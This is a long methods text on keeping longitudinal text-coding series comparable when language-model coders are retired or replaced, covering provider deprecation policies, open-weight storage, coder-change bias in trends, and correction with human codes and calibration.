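A project could avoid the effects of a version change by keeping the same version throughout, but with a hosted model the provider decides whether that is possible. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and checked the models' status as of June 2026. Of those papers, 20,575 used a closed model (one whose parameters are not public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among these 20,575 papers, 71.6% used at least one model whose retirement the provider had announced, and 34.3% used at least one that the provider had already shut down.

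Many of the papers compare several models, so losing one does not ruin the whole study. In 1,348 papers, about one in fifteen, every closed model had been retired. These counts are approximate because only 14% of the mentions included an exact snapshot. Where a paper listed only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

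Both figures are out of date. Dong and colleagues counted 6,513 language-processing papers that mention GPT-4 by name, but they did so before its scheduled shutdown on 23 October 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o, which appears in 1,302 of the papers they examined, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one.

Most of these researchers needed their model only once, and the counts measure whether anyone could rerun their work. A team coding a yearly series needs the model again for its next round.

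### What do the providers promise?

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven dated snapshots that the company has withdrawn from its own service. They lasted between 12 and 25 months from the date in each name, with a median of 14. If a project had coded its first texts on that date and repeated the work every year, only one of the eleven, Claude 3 Haiku, would still have been available for the third round. Two would have been withdrawn on the day of the second round.

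The table shows the minimum notice that three companies promise before retiring general models, and one recent case from each. The description of Google's policy comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

| Provider | Promised notice | Recent case | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced 30 September 2026, retired 30 November | They fail |
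| OpenAI | Six months | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: announced 14 October 2026, shutdown due 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released 13 August 2026, deprecated 8 October | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

These promises can change. An older edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice instead of 60 days. OpenAI still promises six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice. When a hosted model shuts down, customers also lose any versions they trained further on their own examples, so a research team would lose a version it had trained on its human codes. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

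Google's practice of redirecting requests for some models to newer ones is the most dangerous for a longitudinal series, because the coder can change without the researcher noticing. When Anthropic retires a model, an error message alerts the researcher. A script that asks for Gemini 3.7 Flash still gets codes back, but they come from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a methods section based on the script would name the wrong model. In September 2026, Google wrote that it would serve its 2.5 models until further notice, but requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices.

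A provider can also remove a setting while the model is still available. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Earlier versions still accept the setting for models older than Claude 4.7, so a team that runs Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 has to stay on an earlier version to keep its coding protocol. Google deprecated its sampling settings in July 2026.

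Advance notice of a model's shutdown is useful only if somebody acts on it. Kim searched the public code site GitHub for changes in which programmers replaced a retired model, and estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that shut down with a year's notice. Kim studied applications rather than research projects, and some of the late changes were to programs that nobody was actively using. But a research team that reacted as late could no longer run the old and new models on the same texts.

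Some programs failed without a visible error. In one, the error handler returned a fixed answer when the model was missing, so the program identified every dog as a golden retriever. A coding script with the same flaw would give every article the same code.

### Storing an open-weight model

A stored copy of an open-weight model has no shutdown date. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that a researcher who runs a known version on their own machines has a fixed model by definition. The researcher also controls any added instructions and filters. A hosted service may add hidden instructions before the user's prompt or filter the answers, and the company can change either without changing the model's name. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and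 reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prioritize open models.

The two surveys of papers, which both used a language model to find the model names, illustrate the difference. Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can repeat their extraction in ten years. Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI will withdraw from its own service in January 2027. They accessed it through Microsoft, which sets its own dates. It normally schedules retirement for 18 months after launch and restricts new use to existing customers after 12 months.

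Choosing an open model does not guarantee that a study can keep using it if another company runs it. Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently open models extract the structure of a prompt in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, running the models through a single commercial host. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main results. Another researcher could still download a model such as Gemma 3 12B and run it elsewhere, but Sarkar could not verify which parameters the host had been running, so the downloaded copy might not be the same coder. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to repeat much of the analysis but not to collect new data. Hosts can also withdraw models at very short notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers open models, gives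 14 days.

Even when researchers run a downloaded model on their own machine, its codes also depend on the hardware, the software versions and quantisation, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Quantisation means storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 6 at four bits. The smaller version fits on an ordinary graphics card, but the rounding shifts the model's probabilities a little, which could change the code of a borderline article. Differences in hardware, software or quantisation may partly explain why gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict on only 78% of cases when two services ran it with the same prompts.

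A project that needs a fixed coder should therefore store the exact model file it used, the program that runs it and all the settings. Michaelov and colleagues also advise recording where and when the model was downloaded, since its developer may update it or take it down, and, if the licence allows, keeping a copy that others can use.

#### Would a rule requiring open models help?

If journals required open models, replication could become harder for some researchers. Checking a study that used a hosted model takes an account and a little money while the model is available. Checking one that used an open model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes about 140 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips, which many departments do not have. Dong and colleagues found that use of open models above 70 billion parameters was more concentrated in a few institutions than use of closed models. On a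 scale from 0 (every institution has an equal share) to 1 (one institution has it all), the 2026 figures were 0.90 for these open models and about 0.82 for closed models. Researchers in richer countries also tended to use open-weight models more, while use of closed models was only weakly related to national wealth. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that paying per request is easier for poorer institutions than buying hardware.

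Exact reproducibility may also be the wrong goal for a rule. A chapter in *AI and Research Methods* argues that it is often out of reach with language models, because results depend on prompts, versions and settings, and puts more weight on validity and robustness. On that view, a second team learns more by checking whether a finding holds with a different model than by reproducing identical codes.

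These arguments are strong for a study that codes its texts once but weaker for a series, because the team needs the same coder again next year whether or not anyone else checks the work, and it needs only one machine that can run the model. Access for outsiders is then a secondary problem, which the team can reduce by choosing a model small enough for others to run, if that model codes well enough.

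### Does a frozen model remain a good coder?

A stored model has no information about events after its training data end, but the study keeps adding newer texts. These texts contain new nicknames, slogans and scandals, and an article may express distrust through an allusion that readers understand that year. If a newspaper calls an official statement "another" followed by the name of a recent cover-up, the model has to infer the accusation from the article alone.

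The opposite problem affects older texts. A model trained on data up to 2025 may have read how the controversies of 2023 ended. When it codes a 2023 article that neutrally reports a minister's denial, it may recognise the story and treat the denial as a lie. Web search can cause the same mistake, but researchers can switch search off, while they cannot remove what a model learned in training.

Suppose the researchers in the distrust example store the old coder, which normally has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that 20% of articles are truly distrustful every year. The other figures in the table are invented to show how the two problems would combine.

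| Articles published | What differs | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data end | Knowledge of later events raises the false-positive rate to 8% | 22.4% |
| Soon afterwards | Nothing | 20.0% |
| Some years later | 30% of distrustful articles rely on new allusions, and the coder finds only 40% of these | 17.6% |

Distrust seems to fall by almost five points, although the news, the parameters and the prompt have not changed in any way the researchers set out to measure. Rerunning the model would not reveal the problem, because the model would give much the same codes each time. Real effects could be smaller or reversed. For example, information that an accusation later proved false might make the model less likely to code the original article as distrust.

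Topics can have the same effect as dates. Gilardi and colleagues traced ChatGPT's lower accuracy on their newer tweets to a single subject, so a model with more recent training data might have coded those tweets no better. To distinguish the two causes, researchers would need human codes for each period and would have to compare texts on the same subject from before and after the end of the training data. They could also remove names and dates from some older articles and see whether the codes change, although the codebook might require that information.

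A newer model can interpret recent allusions, but its training data also covers the outcomes of more stories. If a project recodes its whole series with each new model, hindsight extends to later stories each time, and the apparent trend in the latest years may change as a result.

Researchers can instead explain new terms in the prompt, which amounts to revising the codebook. If they have stored the model, they can recode the earlier years with the revised prompt, so the same rules apply to every year. With a hosted model, they can do this only until the company retires it.

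### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is an ongoing series in which a language model codes what people use Claude for. The task is similar to coding news coverage, since a classifier sorts each conversation into categories such as occupational tasks, or work, education and personal use. For the fourth report, Anthropic derived five new measures by having Claude answer the same questions about every sampled conversation.

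| Report | Conversations sampled | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | Sorted conversations into occupational tasks |
| March 2025 | February to March 2025 | Compared occupational shares with the first report |
| September 2025 | Described changes over the previous eight months | Added countries and business use |
| January 2026 | One week in November 2025 | Added five measures, including task complexity and AI autonomy |
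| March 2026 | February 2026 | Analysed learning curves |
| June 2026 | Continuous, in spring 2026 | Added a classifier for what each conversation produced |

The model names in these reports are easy to misread because the model that users talked to need not be the one that classified their conversations. The January 2026 report names Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it served most of the sampled conversations. Anthropic's overview of the data published up to March 2026 attaches a model name to every release after the first, such as "using Sonnet 4", without making clear whether that model talked to users or classified the conversations. Anthropic (2026) introduces the new classifier in the June 2026 report, but the main text does not name the model behind it and leaves further changes of method to an appendix.

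The classifier's version matters because several findings come from comparing reports. In March 2025, Anthropic showed which occupational categories had gained or lost share since the first report. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the fifth report shows that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 19% of use in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. People may well have found more varied uses for Claude, but the share would also fall from 24% to about 19% if a new classifier moved one in five of the conversations in those tasks to similar, less common tasks. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can rule it out only if they know that the classifier stayed the same or how the two versions code the same conversations.

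The texts being coded change over time, as do the models available to code them. Claude writes half of each conversation, so every new model that Anthropic releases to users changes the texts. The user base has also shifted from highly technical early adopters to people who bring tasks from lower-wage work.

With the June 2026 report, Anthropic also switched from seven-day samples to sampling some conversations every day. Each seven-day sample included one weekend, so comparisons between them were not distorted by the weekly rise in personal use, from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Seasonal events could still distort them. On 14 April, just before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a weekly sample that included the deadline would show much more interest in tax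 than one taken a month later. Daily sampling reduces this problem in future reports, but comparing them with older reports still means comparing results from different sampling methods.

Many findings in the June report are safer because they compare groups within the same period, such as weekdays with weekends. For instance, Anthropic found that Claude worked more autonomously in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in chat and Cowork, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. To check whether more capable models explained the gap, the researchers compared only conversations served by Sonnet, and the gap was still 0.26 points. If one classifier scored all these conversations, a general tendency to score high would cancel out. But the classifier could still distort the gap if it scores programming sessions higher or lower than equally autonomous chats.

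Outsiders cannot test the classifier on the original conversations, because Anthropic publishes aggregated results rather than the conversations themselves, which are private. But Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of the models it retires, so it could run an old classifier on new conversations long after everyone else has lost access to it.

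## Do changes of coder alter the conclusions of a study?

A downstream estimate is any number calculated from the codes, such as the change since last year or the gap between two kinds of newspaper. When a project has to change coders, the damage to a downstream estimate depends more on which texts the new coder gets wrong than on how many.

### Why do some errors weaken a trend and others reverse it?

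If each article is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, a year's average error is the average of the assigned code minus the true code across that year's articles. The bias in a trend is the second year's average error minus the first year's. In the distrust example, the old coder's average error is zero and the new coder's is six points, so the change of coder adds six points to the trend.

Even with a single coder, the average error changes when the true share changes, because a more common category brings more misses and fewer false alarms. Constant error rates therefore shrink a real change in a yes/no category without reversing it. If a coder's errors on a numerical score average out to zero for every kind of article, the trend in the average score stays correct and only becomes noisier. Errors on a yes/no code cannot average out this way, because the only possible mistake on a true yes is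 a no.

Suppose distrust really rises from 20% to 24%:

| Coder in the first year | Coder in the second year | Reported shares | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20.0% → 23.0% | +3.0 |
| New | New | 26.0% → 29.2% | +3.2 |
| Old | New | 20.0% → 29.2% | +9.2 |
| New | Old | 26.0% → 23.0% | −3.0 |

Either coder gives a usable trend if it codes both years. But if one coder replaces the other between the two years, the measured rise more than doubles or becomes a fall, depending on which coder comes first.

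The same rule applies to regression coefficients. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients and three coders who checked each patient's notes for an adverse reaction. About half of the patients received a new drug, whose true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

| Errors of the simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all codes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
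| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder came closest to the truth. Replacing "received the drug" with "appeared in the second year" makes the last two rows describe a coder whose sensitivity changed between the years.

### What happened when researchers recoded published studies?

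Yang and Wang then recoded the texts of two published studies with eight models, which they ran locally at temperature 0 to nearly eliminate randomness. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. With the original human scores, the programme improved pupils' argumentative essays by a standardised effect size of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B). Agreement with the human graders poorly predicted a model's estimate. The model whose scores correlated best with theirs (0.73) produced a rather modest effect, and the model with the largest effect correlated at 0.65. The same error can arise outside essay grading, because a model that scores one group's texts slightly more harshly than the other's changes the measured difference between the groups.

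The second study is closer to ordinary coding. It tested whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news more than it blames them for bad news, using crowd workers to code whether each news fragment attributed the news to Russian officials. The original estimate was 0.24 in favour of credit. Recoding the fragments with two OpenAI models confirmed it, but recoding them with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result. Gemma and the larger OpenAI model disagreed on half of the fragments. The original estimate may be wrong, because crowd workers agreed less with trained coders than models did in the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues. But the models' opposite results cannot both be right, and a researcher who had used only one model would not have seen that the conclusion depended on which model did the coding.

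Two studies are a small sample, and researchers might have picked them because they were fragile. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) recoded 14 political science studies, published between 2018 and 2025, with 15 models. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a set of published notes on their paper, gives an alpha of 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models and 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original codes. Agreement was higher when the evidence was explicit in the text and lower when the coder had to infer something. In a summary on Bluesky, Yang (2025) called agreement among the models "only moderate" and reported that larger models did better.

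A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, reports that rerunning the original analyses with the models' codes changed the sign or significance of the estimate in 37% of cases. Some estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending only on the model. The 37% also includes much smaller changes, such as a p-value moving from 0.04 to 0.06. Some of the original codes came from classifiers trained on human examples rather than from people, so classifier errors may explain part of the disagreement.

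A better benchmark is how much a second human team would have changed the results. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, applied it to participants' messages from three published experiments. The model's codes differed from research assistants' codes no more than the assistants' codes differed from the original ones. Three experiments from one field do not outweigh the larger study, but they suggest that a new team of human coders could also have changed some of the 14 studies' conclusions.

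#### Scores for exposure to AI

Some studies treat the model's codes as the supposed cause instead of the outcome. Economists who study how AI affects employment often have a language model use a written rubric to judge how much AI could help with each task in an occupation. They combine these judgments into an exposure score and check whether more exposed workers or places have fared worse. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the most widely used rubric to identical tasks with three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

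They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis with each set of scores, comparing the change over time among more exposed workers or counties with the change among less exposed ones. For individual workers, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was significantly negative with one model and positive but not significant with another.

The 3.6-fold gap alone could not have changed the sign, because multiplying every score by 3.6 would only make the coefficient 3.6 times smaller. For the sign to change, the models probably had to disagree about which counties were more exposed. In Zhang and Yang's terms for version shifts, that would be a change in the order of the texts as well as in the origin of the scale. The positive estimate is weak evidence that exposure helped employment, because it could easily be due to chance. Still, a researcher who rescored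 the occupations with a newer model every year could report that exposure had tripled and its effect had disappeared, even if the labour market had not changed.

### How often do a model's codes lead to a wrong conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tried to measure the risk across many kinds of study. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, among them party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers, and had 18 models code the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which asked whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more economically right-wing statements than Labour ones? They ran every test once with the human codes and once with each model's codes, and counted an error whenever the two led to different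 conclusions. The types of error are easiest to see in the distrust series, with 1,000 articles a year:

- Type I: the model's codes show a significant difference and the human codes do not, as in the false rise from 20% to 26%.
- Type II: the human codes show a significant difference and the model's codes do not. A real rise from 20% to 24% would be significant, but the old coder would report a rise to 23%, which is not.
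- Type S: both differences are significant but have opposite signs. The false fall from 26% to 23% would be such an error if the researchers coded 3,000 articles a year.
- Type M: both are significant and have the same sign, but the size is wrong, as when a rise of 4 points appears as 9.2.

The headline risk is half the sum of the rates of the first three error types, because Type I errors can occur only where the human codes show no difference and the other two only where they show one. It was 31% for the models with 70 billion parameters or more and 50% for the smallest. A researcher who ignored the data and always reported "no difference" would also score 50%, so by this measure the smallest models' codes were about as useful as no codes. Missed effects were the most common error.

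The risk was lower for larger and more accurate models, and it varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing. The best predictor was the strength of the result, and where the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. Agreement between the human coders did not predict the risk. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. This is compatible with the studies in which rewording shifted many codes, because a reworded prompt can change which conclusions are wrong without changing how many are.

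Several features of the design affect how to read the 31%. Results close to the significance threshold would often flip if another human team coded the texts, but the 31% includes no comparison with a second human team. Baumann and colleagues also removed the texts on which the human coders disagreed, so they could treat the remaining codes as free of error. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer within 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, so current models would probably do better. However, one model with one prompt coded both groups in every test, so the 31% doesn't include the extra error that differences between coders add to a trend when the coder changes.

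#### Choosing the coder to get a result

The word "hacking" in the title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Choosing among coders has the same effect, but it changes the data instead of the analysis. With 18 models and at least five prompts, a researcher has at least 90 versions of the codes to choose from. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, at least one version produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one version hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Because every version used a plausible model and prompt, a reader of the finished article could hardly detect the selection.

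In a long series, a dishonest or merely hopeful researcher can also choose when to upgrade the model and whether to recode the earlier years with the new one. A researcher who upgrades right after an election and sees the expected jump may not think to check the coder, but would have checked it after an unexpected fall. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt before coding and report every combination they tried.

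### Correcting the trend with human codes

A researcher can remove the bias without knowing why the coder errs, if people code a random sample of the same texts. Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced the method called design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It replaces the code of each text in the human sample with

corrected code = model code + (human code − model code) ÷ sampling probability.

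All other texts keep the model's code. The sampling probability is the chance that a text had of going to the human coders.

In the distrust series, suppose people code 200 of each year's 1,000 articles, chosen at random, so the sampling probability is 0.2. An article that the model coded correctly keeps its code. A missed case gets 0 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and a false alarm gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.2 = −4. These look absurd as codes for single articles, but each article in the sample stands for itself and four others that nobody checked. A typical sample would give:

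| | Old coder, first year | New coder, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the model codes yes | 200 | 260 |
| Misses in the human sample | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms in the human sample | 8 | 16 |
| Total correction | +40 − 40 = 0 | +20 − 80 = −60 |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

The false rise disappears on average. The method needs no assumption about the model's errors, so the two coders can differ in any way.

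Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in the same year, uses the same idea. It subtracts the model's average error in the human-coded sample from the estimate based on all the model's codes. For the second year, the model's estimate is 26% and its average error is 6 percentage points (12 surplus yes codes in 200), which gives 20% again.

#### How precise is the corrected trend?

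The corrected change has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected one. Its 95% interval therefore extends more than six points either way, and a real rise of six points would be significant only about half the time. With the 200 human codes alone, the standard error would be 4 points, so adding the model's 1,000 codes improves precision about as much as adding 110 human codes a year would.

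Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the human sample. If the model coded 10,000 articles a year instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall only from 3.2 to 3.0 points. To reach 2 points, the researchers would also need about 460 human codes a year. The new coder's yes codes are wrong 31% of the time and its no codes about 3% of the time, so the researchers can do somewhat better by checking a larger share of the yes codes. With the best division of the 200 articles, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. The formula works with uneven sampling as long as the researchers know each article's sampling probability and none is zero. Sending people only the articles on which the model is least sure breaks that condition, because the model's confident mistakes would never be found.

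Correction can also make an estimate worse. With 200 human codes a year, the noise it adds outweighs the bias it removes unless the change of coder moved the share by more than about 2.6 points, which researchers cannot know beforehand. *Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, from the same set of notes as the 37% figure, reports that correction with 200 to 400 human codes can be worse than none and becomes reliably better at 600 to 1,000, and Yang gives the same range. But the notes also report that nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only about 77% of the time without correction, compared with about 95% with it. An uncorrected estimate may therefore be closer to the truth on average but still mislead because its interval is too narrow.

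In Baumann and colleagues' tests, correction brought false positives down to the normal level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human codes and no model codes kept the false positive rate to about 10%. They say 100 human codes outperform 100,000 from a model, but they compare only false positives. A sample that small rarely gives a statistically significant result. In the distrust series, 100 human codes a year would reliably detect only changes well over ten points.

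Rare categories are the hardest. If only 1% of articles are distrustful, about six in seven of the old coder's yes codes are false alarms, and the simple correction is twice as noisy as the 200 human codes alone. Design-based supervised learning helps by training a second, statistical model on the human-coded texts to predict the human code from the language model's code and other information. It then uses these predictions in place of the language model's code. The second model can learn that when this coder says yes, the probability that the human code is also yes is only about 0.14. The method splits the texts into parts and predicts the human codes for each part with a model trained on the others, so that no text helps to predict its own code.

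Better predictions also make the correction less noisy. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found on three datasets that the choice of coder could reverse the sign of a coefficient, and that correction restored valid estimates but made them less precise. Combining several open-weight models recovered much of the lost precision. They add that a coefficient can shift even when a coder's F1 scores are stable, if the few codes that change belong to texts with a large influence on the regression, so researchers should check how much the coefficient varies across runs.

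#### Why does the human sample need renewing?

Coding one large human sample in the first year and reusing it every year would not correct for a change of coder. That sample measures only the old coder's errors, which cancel out, so the new coder's 26% would stay unchanged. In the formula, articles from the second year would have a sampling probability of zero, so the correction could not be calculated.

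Even a frozen coder needs new human codes, because only human codes of recent articles will reveal the misses caused by unfamiliar allusions. The earlier human codes don't depend on the model, so they can still correct any later coder's codes of the same articles.

#### What does the correction assume about the human codes?

The correction treats the human code as the true one, so it estimates the share that the human coders would have reported if they had read every article. Suppose the coders find 90% of the distrustful articles and wrongly count 5% of the others. The corrected series would then be 22% in both years. This would distort the trend only slightly, although a real rise of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

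A change in the human team can also create a false trend. If next year's coders wrongly count 8% of the other articles instead of 5%, the corrected share rises to 24.4%, and the researchers will have replaced a false trend from the model with a smaller one from the people. A larger sample of human codes would not reveal this error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the problem of imperfect human codes. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a text may have no single true code, in which case the formula corrects the model towards whichever reading the human coder chose. If two people each code the sample, the researcher can calculate the corrected trend with each person's codes, and the difference between the two results shows how much the trend depends on the choice of coder.

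## How can a series be kept comparable when the coder has to change?

Government statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1999 the United States began to classify causes of death by the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), after 20 years with the ninth. The tenth revision has about 8,000 categories instead of about 5,000, and some new rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several illnesses. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured how much this disturbed the statistics. They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes, coded them again under ICD-10, mostly with software, and calculated a ratio for each cause:

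comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 raised the count of deaths from septicemia, a severe blood infection, from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. One likely reason is that ICD-10 puts septic shock under septicemia, whereas ICD-9 put it among ill-defined symptoms. A comparison of the raw figures for 1998 and 1999 would have shown septicemia deaths jumping by about a fifth. The count for viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83. The CDC therefore advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio for that cause before comparing it with the 1999 rate.

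The ratio captures only the net effect. Anderson and colleagues point out that a ratio of 1.00 can mean that equal numbers of deaths moved into and out of a category. These offsetting moves don't change the national total, but CDC warns that the ratios may not suit figures for a single age group, race or sex, because the causes of death differ between groups.

Educational testers check for changes in the scorers by giving them old work to score. NAEP, the school assessment whose reading scores dropped in 1986, has its current scorers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones. In 2020, for example, scorers rescored answers from a 2012 reading test for nine-year-olds. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, expects the new and original scores to agree about as well as two scorers did in the earlier year.

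Human scoring can stay very steady over the years. Measurement Inc., a test-scoring company, summarises research on essays and short answers in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. Scorers became slightly stricter on some essay traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points.

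Rescoring can mislead if researchers choose the old texts carelessly. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, calculated that exact agreement and the usual t-test can both be far off in this design, including when software does some of the scoring. In the distrust example, if researchers pick 100 articles that the old coder coded yes and 100 that it coded no, to get plenty of each, the new coder will code about 74 of the first group and 14 of the second as yes. That total of 88, against the old coder's 100, makes the new coder look stricter, although on the full year's articles it gives 260 yes codes and the old coder gives 200. Weighting each group by its share of the year's articles corrects the estimate: 0.20 × 74% + 0.80 × 14% = 26%. Donoghue and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting, but warn that ordinary significance tests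 may still not apply to the result.

### Recode, link or correct?

If the texts still exist, the simplest fix is to have the new coder recode the texts from every year. Cost is seldom an obstacle, since cheap models can code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. But newspaper licences expire, platforms delete posts, and some projects keep only the codes to protect people's privacy. Recoding the surviving texts can also bias the past. If a platform has deleted its most abusive posts, its early years will look more civil than they were. Even if every text survives, the new model's training data may include how old stories ended, which could change how it codes them. Recoding also changes published figures, so a project should keep each edition of its series.

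Linking needs texts from only one period, but both coders must be available at the same time. In the distrust example, the researchers would have both coders code the first year's 1,000 articles and find that the old coder reports 20% and the new one 26%. They could then multiply every earlier figure by 1.30, as the mortality statisticians do, or add six points. The two methods give the same overall figure for that year but different figures for groups within it. Suppose that half of the articles come from broadsheets and half from tabloids, and that 10% of the broadsheet articles and 30% of the tabloid articles are truly distrustful.

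| | Old coder | New coder | Old × 1.30 | Old + 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadsheets | 12.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| Tabloids | 27.5% | 34.0% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| All articles | 20.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

Adjusting by the ratio would make distrust seem to rise by almost two points in the broadsheets and fall by as much in the tabloids, although nothing had changed. Adding six points is more accurate here, but the ratio might be more accurate for other pairs of coders. The same error arises between years if the true share moves far from its level in the overlap.

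A link between old and new scores works when the new coder is stricter or more lenient by a similar amount on all kinds of text. It can't correct a change in the order of the texts. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line formula on 24 anchors to convert old scores into new ones, and required it to remove at least two thirds of the gap between the versions' averages on other proposals. The formula missed this target for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors within a two-point range, which was too narrow to estimate the slope. When fitted on random samples of 40 or more ordinary proposals, the formula typically removed 76% to 81% of Qwen's gap. For Gemma, it still missed the target in 77% of attempts with 80 proposals, because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

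Correcting each period against human codes works whatever kind of error the new coder makes, and it doesn't need the old coder. It is the only one of these repairs available to a team that has lost both its model and its old texts, provided that people coded a random sample at the time. It takes the most labour, and with 200 human codes a year the estimated change between two years is uncertain by more than six points either way.

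### How many anchors does calibration need?

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Portuguese essays after finishing the registered analysis. This meant estimating each model's average gap from the human scores on a few anchor essays, subtracting that gap from the model's other scores, and measuring the typical error that remained.

| Calibration | Typical error (of 1,000 points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
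| Constant, from 10 anchors | 167 |
| Constant, from 30 anchors | 162 |
| Constant, from 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors give most of the improvement possible with a constant. Most of the remaining disagreement is about particular essays, and no constant can remove it. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse (178) because it fitted the quirks of the anchors.

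Removing the average gap between coders matters most for a trend. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on 100 essays each reduced the false 133-point decline between them to 0.1 points on average. But a school calibrates only once, and the error from a single calibration had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so the false change would be within 13 points either way in 95% of cases. This linking error could hide a real improvement of ten points.

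The results are less encouraging for categories. Sunkavalli also converted the scores to pass or fail, with a cutoff of 600 points. Before calibration, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibrating with 100 anchors cut that to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays then failed under the human scores and passed under the model's. The reported pass rate would be six points too high, even though calibration had removed the gap between the average scores. Researchers who publish a pass rate should therefore calibrate the rate itself.

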